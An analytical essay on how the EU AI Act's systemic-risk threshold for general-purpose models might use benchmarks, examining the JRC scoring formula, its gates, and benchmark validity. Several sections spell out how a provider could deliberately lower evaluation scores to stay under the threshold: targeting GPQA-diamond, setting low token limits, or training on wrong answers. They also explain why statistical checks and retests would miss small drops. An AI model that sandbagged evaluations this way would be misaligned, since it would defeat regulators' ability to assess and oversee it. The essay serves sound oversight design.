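The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models classed as general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report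 serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

Article 3 of the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This threshold is relative, so it rises as the best models improve, and a model can fall below it without changing. Read literally, the definition would cover only models at least as good as the best one. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead treat the "most advanced" models as a group and set the threshold between the group's weakest member and the strongest model outside it, though someone still has to decide which models belong to the group.

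Under Article 51, a model can enter the category in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

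For that decision, the European Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list, which includes the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computation used, and benchmarks and evaluations. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

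### Benchmarks beside training compute

Training compute is a practical legal test because a provider can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on prompts, harnesses or answer keys. But it is only a proxy for capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that capability also depends heavily on training data quality, so a well-trained model could stay under the compute threshold and still match models above it. Benchmarks could help identify such a model.

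Benchmark thresholds would also create a timing problem. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. Providers can predict that date fairly well when the threshold is based on compute. But a model could reach a benchmark threshold weeks before anyone ran the benchmark, so a provider would have a reason to delay running it.

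As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any benchmark-based test. Article 51, with all amendments up to 27 July 2026, contains one number, 10²⁵, and names no benchmark. The Commission can add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without changing the Act itself. For now, the JRC formula is a proposal with no legal force.

The duties are in force, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if those fail.

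Low scores can already help a provider, even without an official benchmark. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider would have to demonstrate this from the model's capabilities. Poor benchmark results are obvious evidence to include, though the Commission can reject the argument.

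### Working through the JRC formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues' worked example combines four benchmark scores into one number, using the weights of the first principal component. Scores enter as fractions, so 73.5% becomes 0.735:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, L its result on level 5 of MATH, and H its result on HumanEval.

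The threshold is 0.99, the score of a reference model, GPT-4o. The table shows the calculations for that score and for the score of Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model that ranks one place higher.

| | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result | Qwen's result | Weight × result | Drop that would put Qwen level with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.714 | 1.856 | 4.4 points |
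| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.449 | 1.468 | 3.5 points |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.603 | 1.387 | 5.0 points |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.823 | 1.630 | 5.8 points |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 | |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 1.09 | |
| Published score | | | 0.993 | | 1.108 | |

The totals fall slightly short of the published scores because the printed weights are rounded. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that providers plug their own results into the formula. A provider whose model exactly matched GPT-4o would get 0.98, below the threshold of 0.99, and wrongly conclude that the model was exempt. An official version of the formula would need weights with more decimal places.

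Qwen's published score is 0.115 above GPT-4o's. Each point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.0327 to the overall score, so Qwen would fall below the line if it lost about 3.5 points there, or roughly seven of the 198 questions, and kept its other scores.

Losing a point on GPQA-diamond lowers the overall score more than losing a point on any of the other three benchmarks. All four contribute almost equally to the first component, but the method divides each contribution by the spread of the models' scores on that benchmark. GPQA-diamond has the smallest spread, so it gets the largest weight. A provider that wanted to stay below the threshold could work this out from the formula.

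The choice of reference model matters far more than seven questions do. Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold when GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do when o1-preview is. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their use of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that, by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

### The cheap tests that come first

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model MMLU-Pro first and stop testing any that scored below 65%. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed this second stage would go on to the remaining tests and the formula. The percentages are illustrative.

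In the JRC table, the first gate would remove 19 of the 33 models. GPT-4o passes it easily, with 73.5%, but only just passes the second, with 43.9% on GPQA-diamond (the minimum is 40%) and 47.6% on MATH-level-5 (the minimum is 45%). Eight more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond would have put GPT-4o, the model that defines the threshold, below 40%.

It isn't completely clear whether a model must fail both tests to be excused or only one. Hobbhahn and colleagues excuse a model that scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean both. Elsewhere they write of models that do poorly on "individual benchmarks", which suggests that one failure is enough. The difference affects two models in their table: Llama 3.1 405B, which fails GPQA-diamond and barely passes MATH-level-5, and Claude 3 Opus, which passes the first and fails the second. Neither is near the final threshold, but a provider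 trying to avoid the duties would much prefer a rule that requires only one failure.

The gates also remove one of the formula's strengths, that failing a single test can't easily hide a model's high overall level. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest score in the table, 3.107, and got 79.2% on MMLU-Pro. If it had scored zero on MMLU-Pro and the same on everything else, the formula would still give it about 1.05, which is above GPT-4o. Under the tiered procedure, a drop to 64.9% on that test alone would have ended the assessment. An authority could reduce this risk and keep most of the savings by running the later question-and-answer tests itself on some of the models that fail the first gate.

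### A stable ranking and an unstable line

When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed benchmarks, few pairs of models changed order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

Removing one of the four benchmarks gave tau values from 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave values from 0.80 to 0.88. The choice of models used to calculate the weights mattered less, since removing 20 of the 33 at random still gave an average of 0.98. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, but they call the analysis preliminary and say that a real one would need more rigour.

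The results support the broad ranking, but under a legal threshold, a model's status depends only on whether it is above or below the reference. If Qwen and GPT-4o swapped places and nothing else moved, Qwen's legal status would change, even though only one of the 528 pairs would switch and tau would fall by 0.004.

Dropping one benchmark could make that happen. Qwen beats GPT-4o by 12.7 points on MATH-level-5 and by one point on GPQA-diamond, and loses on the other two tests. Without MATH-level-5, and with the other weights unchanged, Qwen would trail GPT-4o by about 0.18. Recalculating the weights would change that number but probably not the order. An authority that removed MATH-level-5 because it was saturated, which is a valid reason under the JRC criteria, would therefore probably also release Qwen from the extra duties.

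Small random errors could do the same. In their mildest test, Hobbhahn and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to every score, and tau was still 0.97. If the weights and threshold stay fixed, this noise gives a model's combined score a standard deviation of about 0.13, slightly more than Qwen's margin. Qwen would fall below the threshold about one time in five, and Mistral Large, which is 0.05 below GPT-4o, would rise above the threshold about one time in three.

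Hobbhahn and colleagues consider errors of this size large, which is probably right for MMLU-Pro, with its thousands of questions, but not for GPQA-diamond. The standard error of a 45% score on 198 questions is 3.5 points, which is also how far Qwen is above the threshold. Averaging three runs, as the procedure requires, reduces only the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Having the authority retest models on more questions when they score within a narrow band around the threshold would deal with this better than a single cut-off.

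### How DeepSeek-R1 failed by accident

The JRC table also contains an accidental example of poor elicitation. DeepSeek-R1, which kept running out of tokens, scored −2.658, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.827, well above GPT-4o. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it at the first stage of the tiered procedure.

R1's score of 7.1% on GPQA-diamond was not credible, because guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, shows a similar pattern, with 80.5% on HumanEval and less than 3% on each of the other three tests. That also looks like a fault in the test setup, though Hobbhahn and colleagues identify only the fault affecting R1 and warn that there may be others.

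A smaller fault would be much harder to notice. If a token limit cut off only the longest tenth of a model's answers, the score would drop by a few points and still look plausible. The procedure for the question-and-answer tests sets the temperature, the prompting style and the number of runs but no minimum token budget, so a provider could follow every written rule and still choose a limit that was slightly too low. Hobbhahn and colleagues think poor elicitation is unlikely on these tests because their procedure is so detailed, but these are the tests on which R1 failed.

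Martino Lena (2026) makes a related complaint about safety testing in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Applied to benchmarks, the taxonomy would at least make the token limit visible.

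### Testing the answers to deliberate low scores

Research shows that models can underperform on some tests while doing as well as before on others, so a normal result on one benchmark doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance on another. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards against providers that lower their scores on purpose.

They first argue that reputation deters providers from reporting low scores, because customers see benchmark scores as a sign of quality. This should stop a leading company from sabotaging its model on all benchmarks. It is a much weaker deterrent for a model just above the threshold, where a drop of 3.5 points on one test might be enough to avoid the duties and few customers would notice. A provider could also advertise a high score from one test setup and send the authority a lower score from another. The authority can compare the two, but the provider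 could credibly blame the harness, because differences between harnesses are common.

The second safeguard is the ban on training on the test questions, which applies to lowering scores as well as raising them. A provider can get round a narrow ban by training on reworded versions. In the MuSR experiment, training on such variants raised scores even on unseen questions, and training on wrong answers could plausibly lower them in the same way. The ban also doesn't cover a system prompt or a token limit, since neither involves training.

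Hobbhahn and colleagues expect statistical analysis to catch violations but don't specify a method. The natural method is to compare scores on public and hidden questions, as was done with GSM1k. For a model scoring near 45% on GPQA-diamond, the 198 public questions alone contribute a standard error of 3.5 points to that comparison, which the authority can't reduce by writing more hidden questions. A deliberate drop of 3.5 points would usually go undetected. The method could detect a drop of 15 points, which a provider might need if its model was far above the threshold.

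Whistleblowers could reveal gaming that statistics can't detect. The AI Office now has a Whistleblower Tool that lets people who work with providers securely report possible violations. It should work best against a plan that needs several people, such as training a model to fail. It is less likely to help if one engineer picks a token limit and nobody else knows why, or if the engineer sincerely thinks the limit is reasonable.

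The most useful safeguard is the authority's own test. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the authority's result prevail if it is substantially better than the provider's "with the same methods". This would catch a provider that misreported its score, but not one that lowered its score by setting a low token limit, because the authority would get the same low score with the same limit. The rule would be stronger if the authority could use any reasonable method. "Substantially" should also be given a numerical value, because near the threshold a difference of three or four points can decide the outcome.

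If the authority could choose its methods freely, it could use more tokens and better tools to draw out an ability that the provider's test missed. But it might still get the same low score if the provider has trained the model to fail.

The legal basis for such tests now exists. The European Commission set out in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 how it will evaluate models itself and select independent experts to help. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, also covers the technical means by which providers must give access. WSGR Data Advisor adds that providers can be fined for giving inaccurate information or refusing access, a deterrent missing from the JRC list. Knowingly reporting a false score is therefore riskier than choosing a weak but defensible test setup.

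Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff work on AI safety. A team of that size can repeat the question-and-answer tests for every model near the threshold. Serious elicitation on agent tests takes far more work, and Hobbhahn and colleagues think deliberate under-elicitation is easiest on those tests.

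### Adding safety benchmarks

The points above concern whether a score reflects a model's capability, not whether capability reflects risk. Under Recital 111 of the Act, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability, but Hobbhahn and colleagues exclude from their scope the question of whether their method is suitable for classifying models by systemic risk.

In a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model below the frontier on general tests could still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that a highly capable model isn't necessarily high-risk. He proposes a "dual trigger" that pairs capability scores with safety benchmarks for particular harms: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.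 To limit costs, only models that pass a capability threshold, or that providers intend for high-risk fields, would take the most demanding safety tests.

Safety benchmarks are currently a weaker basis for duties than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren says they are still under development, and that many cover very narrow problems or use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. He also wants human experts to directly attack the models being tested, because fixed tests can miss unforeseen harms.

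The second trigger changes what a provider would want to fake. The provider wants to show both customers and regulators a good score on a test of whether a model resists dangerous requests, so it has a reason to train the model on the test prompts. AI Luminate, a safety benchmark that Vanschoren describes, keeps some of its prompts private to prevent this. The provider still wants a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge.

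Under the tiers, the second trigger also depends partly on the first. A provider that kept its model below the capability threshold could also escape the most demanding safety tests, unless it intended the model for a high-risk field. Those tests would then miss the kind of model that worries Vanschoren, one that looks unremarkable on general benchmarks but is dangerous in a particular area.

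## Validity and other criteria proposed in place of popularity

None of the five JRC criteria directly requires checking that a benchmark is well made or that it measures the ability in its title. Researchers have proposed several standards that do, but people who want a particular benchmark included or excluded can exploit those too.

### Quality checklists

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rated 24 AI benchmarks against 46 quality criteria drawn from earlier research and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The criteria cover four of the five stages of a benchmark's life. They omit the fifth, retirement, because nobody can assess it while a benchmark is in use.

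| Stage | Examples of criteria | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Makers define the ability, involve experts and report human performance | 10.8 |
| Implementation | Evaluation code works; a script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Makers explain how they collected the data and discuss limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users can report problems to a named contact | 9.6 |

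A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its makers mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues regard an average of 10 as reasonably good. MMLU came last with 5.5 and GPQA got 11.0, although MMLU has nearly six times as many citations. The makers of 14 of the 24 benchmarks neither tested the same model more than once nor reported how uncertain the scores were.

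Every criterion counts equally, so a developer can raise a benchmark's rating through documentation alone. In a plain average, a benchmark that starts at 5.5 reaches 10 once it goes from 0 to 15 on 14 of the 46 criteria. The developer could achieve this by adding a licence, a contact address, a quick-start guide, code comments and ten similar items, without changing any questions. A benchmark whose developer only mentioned all 46 issues would average 5, almost as much as MMLU.

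Reuel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that even the easy improvements make a benchmark better. That's true, since a contact address, for example, gives people somewhere to report a wrong answer. But their reply doesn't help a selector tell a sound benchmark from one that is only well documented. The rating also leaves out resistance to gaming, which depends on context and is hard to verify, and construct validity, which would take experts in each field to judge.

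*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) provides a later checklist for developers of coding benchmarks. Developers are to consider whether their benchmark can distinguish between models and whether repeated runs give stable results. A developer who had considered stability could tick that item even if the results were unstable.

An audit of the questions themselves is harder to fake. Land and Bikel found suspicious answer keys using only models' answers. But when they measured how well their method worked, they assumed every answer key in GPQA-diamond was right, because checking them takes specialist knowledge. Audits are therefore hardest to confirm on the difficult tests that regulators are most likely to need.

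### What a valid test would have to show

A carefully documented test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) explains the main forms of validity with a hypothetical example in which a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and its developer claims that it can reason.

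| Form of validity | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Content | The problems cover everything that reasoning involves |
| Criterion | Olympiad scores predict or agree with an accepted measure, such as a test of common-sense reasoning |
| Structural | The scores reflect the separate skills that make up reasoning |
| Convergent | Models that do well also do well on other tests of reasoning |
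| Discriminant | The scores don't just track something else, such as memorisation |
| External | The ability carries over to other settings, such as textbook problems in a different format |
| Consequential | Relying on the scores does no harm, for example by narrowing research to olympiad problems |

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on the claim drawn from a test as well as the test itself. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Someone using their framework states the claim, then decides whether it is about something directly measurable or an abstract ability, and how far the claim goes beyond what the test measured.

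A high GPQA score is fairly good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts wrote the questions. It is much weaker evidence of a general reasoning ability that extends beyond human specialisms. To support the broader claim, AI researchers would need a tested account of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable results, and they don't have one yet.

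A regulator faces the same gap. Anyone can check whether a model beats GPT-4o on six tests, but saying it has "high-impact capabilities" is a more abstract claim. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that classification under Article 51 could become meaningless if the chosen benchmarks don't capture the risk.

### What 445 benchmarks offered as evidence

Few benchmark makers provide this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters*, led by Andrew Bean, used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked those by hand and reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

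Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

About 27% relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain. This can bias a test in ways its makers never intended. The AIME contest, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score wouldn't show how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

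The team turned its findings into an eight-part checklist and tried it on GSM8K. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. They also credited its makers with having people check the questions before release. A benchmark can therefore do well in this kind of review and still contain errors, such as GSM8K's wrong total for Marin and Nancy's apples.

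Two of the reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An authority and a provider could therefore reach different verdicts in good faith.

The simplest way to game construct validity is to define the ability after seeing the scores. Suppose a provider writes puzzles that its own model does well on. If scores on the puzzles correlate with scores on mathematics tests, the provider can call the ability "reasoning" and cite convergent validity. If they don't, it can call the ability "creativity" and cite discriminant validity.

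Whether a benchmark's correlations support its validity depends on how its makers define what it measures. *EQ-Bench* (2023) introduced a test of emotional intelligence whose scores correlated strongly with MMLU but less strongly with SECEU, another test of emotional intelligence. If the test is meant to measure a distinct emotional skill, this pattern counts against it, unless SECEU is the faulty test. But *EQ-Bench* also aimed for scores that matched users' impressions of a model's intelligence, and for that purpose a strong correlation with general tests counts in its favor. There is no sign that this aim was changed to fit the results. Someone choosing a benchmark could rule out that possibility by requiring its makers to publish the definition and the expected correlations before they test any models.

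### Predicting results on other tests

A test can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If olympiad scores reliably predict how well models solve linear algebra problems, someone who needs linear algebra can rely on the scores without defining "mathematical reasoning".

Zhu compared this predictive standard with a structural one, which requires a group of tests to form a factor of its own. On Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard, the four tests of paid work or long tasks with tools (GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two from the τ-bench family) met the predictive standard but not the structural one. Several factors predicted their scores better than a single index did, and the gain was reliably above zero on three of the four.

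Zhu predicted scores on a hidden test from the other 11. To keep the comparison fair, Zhu recalculated the factors without the models whose scores were being predicted. Errors are in standard deviations of the hidden scores.

| Information used | Variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average score on the other tests | 77% | 0.47 |
| First factor alone | 11% | 0.95 |
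| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |

The three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 compared with the plain average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The decision-tree methods that gave the opposite result were also less accurate overall.

The two standards give different results mainly because one is much harder to meet. To count as separate, the second factor needed a variance (λ) above 1.57, about the most that random data of the same size would produce, but it reached only 0.91. The prediction test required only a small gain that was unlikely to be due to chance. Both results can be right if the tests contain a little information that a single number misses, but not enough to amount to a separate ability.

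Zhu suggests that makers of new benchmarks run both tests. If a benchmark passes both, it measures a new ability. If it passes only the prediction test, it shares some finer structure with existing benchmarks. If it passes neither, it only measures general progress again.

Even a pass would be little evidence of how models perform outside the leaderboard, because Zhu's targets were scores on other benchmarks, not the quality of actual work. The predictors also included the other three work-related tests, so the study doesn't show that academic tests alone contain the extra information.

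Anyone free to choose the outcome can make a test look predictive. To argue that several factors beat a single index, someone could report only τ³-Banking, where the gain was 0.056, or they could argue the opposite by reporting only τ²-Bench, where the interval included zero. The choice of baseline matters even more. Zhu used the average score, which is hard to beat. The gain would have looked about 19 times as large against the first factor alone.

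The easiest way for a company to make its benchmark look valid is to compare it with an outcome that improves over time. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in work-related scores, without any benchmark. A company could therefore announce that its new test "explains nearly half" of the differences in some business result when it has shown only that newer, larger models do better. Someone choosing benchmarks could prevent this by naming the outcome in advance and comparing models released at about the same time.

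### Agreement with other benchmarks

Makers of a new benchmark often support it by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed more than 50 benchmarks and found that the result depends on which models and which established benchmark the makers choose. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared.

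High overall agreement can hide complete disagreement about how the best models rank. Suppose two tests of 20 models put the same 15 at the bottom in the same order, but rank the top five in opposite orders. Only 10 of the 190 pairs switch places, so tau is 0.89 overall, even though it is −1 among the top five. Perlitz and colleagues found that real benchmarks almost never agree on the top three.

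The reference benchmark may also be biased. *LiveBench* (2024) reports correlations of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena and 0.88 with ArenaHard. Two versions of GPT-4 did much better on ArenaHard than on LiveBench, probably because GPT-4 was ArenaHard's judge. A new test with the same bias would have agreed more closely with ArenaHard and so looked more valid.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new test with the combined results of many suitable benchmarks, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reporting agreement among similar models as well as across the whole range. This makes the figures steadier, but redundant tests still score well. A reworded copy of MMLU would agree with MMLU almost perfectly and add no new information. If the reference set contains several coding tests, another coding test will also look better than a test of a neglected skill.

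Benchmark makers can use low agreement with other tests as evidence too, by saying that their test measures something new. High agreement can also be a reason to reject a test. Perlitz and colleagues describe a 2021 study that found high agreement among question-answering datasets and concluded that the field didn't need any more of them. Unless selectors say beforehand whether a test should agree with the others, they can use almost any correlation to support the decision they prefer.

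### The ratio of signal to noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, judge a benchmark by how well it separates models compared with how much its scores fluctuate. They divide its signal by its noise:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's late scores / their mean

The late scores come from copies of the model, called checkpoints, that are saved near the end of training. Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 42%, with a mean of 36%, and a typical model's late scores also average 36%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The signal is 0.333, the noise is 0.0167, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

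The ratio is meant for developers who test ideas on small models before training a large one. Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 collections of text. For each benchmark, they checked how often small models ranked the collections in the same order as models with about a billion parameters. Benchmarks with higher ratios produced matching rankings more often, with a correlation of 0.79, while signal alone and noise alone predicted this agreement poorly.

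They also improved some benchmarks by dropping noisy parts. Some subsets with fewer than half the questions had a higher ratio than the full test and gave better predictions. For a regulator, though, dropping noisy parts could remove a skill that matters just because models' scores on it are unstable.

The signal depends on only the best and worst models, so a single weak model can inflate it. If the example included a 26th model that scored 12%, and the noise stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 20 to about 51, even though the benchmark would be no better at separating the other 25. Heineman and colleagues limit this inflation by comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing. Outsiders usually can't calculate the noise for commercial models, because providers rarely publish checkpoints.

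A high ratio also doesn't show what a benchmark measures. A benchmark that scored models on the length of their answers could still have a high ratio. The same objection applies to hardness and separability, two of the three measures of quality proposed in *The Measure of All Measures*. The third, diversity, at least depends on which topics and languages a benchmark covers.

### Reliable rankings from unreliable scores

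The computer scientist Moritz Hardt is more hopeful about benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) discusses gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, but argues that a benchmark can still rank models correctly when their scores mean little. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". On the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he writes that statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but researchers put them online for everyone and the field advanced anyway.

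His best evidence comes from *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), a dataset built to be the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each, but as different as possible in other ways. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, and people checked its labels. ImageNot has arbitrary categories that don't appear in ImageNet, and software chose its pictures from the web by their captions, so many of its labels are wrong.

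Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known types of neural network on ImageNot from scratch, with the same budget for adjusting each one. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, though their scores were lower. AlexNet, the weakest, scored 57% on ImageNet and about 40% on ImageNot, while the strongest scored 85% and about 60%. On both datasets, the strongest scored about one and a half times as much as AlexNet.

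There is similar evidence for language models. Zhu cites a companion study that built a price index from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

This is encouraging for the JRC method, which depends only on whether a model ranks above or below a reference model. But the nine networks span about a decade of research, and their ImageNet scores differ by as much as 28 points, while leading language models are often within a point or two of one another. Language models also have different training data, whereas every network in the experiment learned from the same images. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities. They also cite earlier work in which rankings didn't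 fully carry over to some smaller, older image datasets.

Other researchers have found rankings that change easily. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) showed that models tend to succeed or fail together on related questions, and that accounting for this can reorder models on major benchmarks. *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* (Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka) attributes much of the variation in rankings to implementation details that aren't visible in published scores. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) says that researchers often change their minds about which algorithm is best when they change the experimental settings. Hardt himself, in work with Zhang, found that rankings become less stable as a benchmark's tasks become more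 varied.

Someone choosing a benchmark could also use Hardt's argument to defend a bad one. They could dismiss errors in the answer key by saying that "only the order matters", then rank models whose scores differ by less than the key's error rate.

Hardt's remedy, described in the 2026 conference paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt), is to give every model the same extra training on a benchmark's type of task before the test. A model whose developer has already trained it for that task then has less of a head start, and different benchmarks rank models more similarly. This would make the choice of benchmark less important. The extra training might also undo some deliberate underperformance.

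An authority would need permission and technical access to train each provider's model, which an ordinary API often doesn't allow. The results would also show what a model can do after extra training, which may be more than customers get from the version on sale.

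## Who makes the choice, and under what rules

Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the body that selects the benchmarks overrule arbitrary indicators. That body would also make most of the other judgement calls, and in a simplified version of their formula, it could weight each benchmark according to its own view of what matters.

A multi-disciplinary expert group would help, but Hobbhahn and colleagues describe its role in two ways. In their abstract, the group oversees the selection, but in their chapter on the criteria, the authority can ask it for recommendations or even new benchmarks. An adviser, unlike an overseer, could not block a bad choice, and a group that wrote benchmarks would have to judge its own work. The JRC has already managed a similar pool of 15 outside experts, who worked on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models between September 2024 and June 2025.

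The six-monthly review would cover the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions for running each test. Saturation is the only reason Hobbhahn and colleagues give for removing a benchmark, so one with leaked answers could stay as long as the leading models scored below its ceiling. They want the authority to publish any changes to the instructions if providers test their own models, but they don't ask it to publish its reasons for adding or dropping a benchmark.

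### Discretion against fixed rules

A provider can study a fixed rule and find the easiest way around it, such as deliberately scoring a few points lower on the benchmark with the largest weight. An authority with discretion can drop a benchmark the week its answers leak, or admit a good one that has only 60 citations. It can also keep its choice secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether to publish the method, the benchmarks and the reference model, since providers need them only if they assess themselves.

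Secrecy would leave providers unable to work out whether the extra duties apply to them. Whether or not the basket is public, the authority's discretion gives companies a reason to lobby. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B are next to each other in the JRC table. With a plain average of the four benchmarks, Qwen scores 64.7 and GPT-4o 63.8, so Qwen is above the threshold. If the authority raised HumanEval's weight from a quarter to a third and split the rest equally, GPT-4o would be slightly ahead and Qwen would avoid the extra duties. Alibaba could make a respectable case for that change, because programming is an important skill and nobody could prove that a third was too much.

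Knowing the scores in advance can bias the choice of benchmarks even without lobbying. Most scores are public by the time of a review, so the authority would know how each choice affects each model's result. An official who already thinks Qwen is the weaker model may sincerely find MATH-level-5, the benchmark where Qwen does best relative to GPT-4o, a little less convincing than the others.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about benchmarks often build them. The JRC study, for example, offers a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified that is Hobbhahn's own. The study discloses this, and there's no sign that he gains from it. But an expert group would regularly face the same situation, sometimes with members whose funding or reputation depends on a benchmark's success.

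### How existing selectors handle it

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had reached version 5 of its index by October 2026. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, a review of the benchmarking industry, Lambert (2026) argues that developers know how to raise a score, though doing so is expensive, but know much less clearly how to create meaningful tests for the best models. An index maker therefore has to keep replacing its tests without much agreement on what should replace them. Each replacement can change the ranking, so a quoted score needs the index's version number.

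Epoch AI publishes the formula for its index and a list of the included benchmarks, and discloses that Google DeepMind funded the original paper. An outsider can use this information to check for near-duplicate tests or a possible conflict of interest. But because Epoch AI fits all the ratings together, adding a benchmark can shift the rating of a model that never took it. A reader who sees a rating change can't tell from the number alone whether the model did well on a new test or Epoch AI changed the set of benchmarks.

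Evaluators who follow NIST's draft guidance state their objective before they pick a test, though the guidance doesn't supply a set of benchmarks. Stating the objective first makes it harder to hide that a test was chosen in hindsight, because anyone can compare the choice with the objective. But it doesn't determine which of two suitable tests to use, and an evaluator can write an objective broad enough to fit either.

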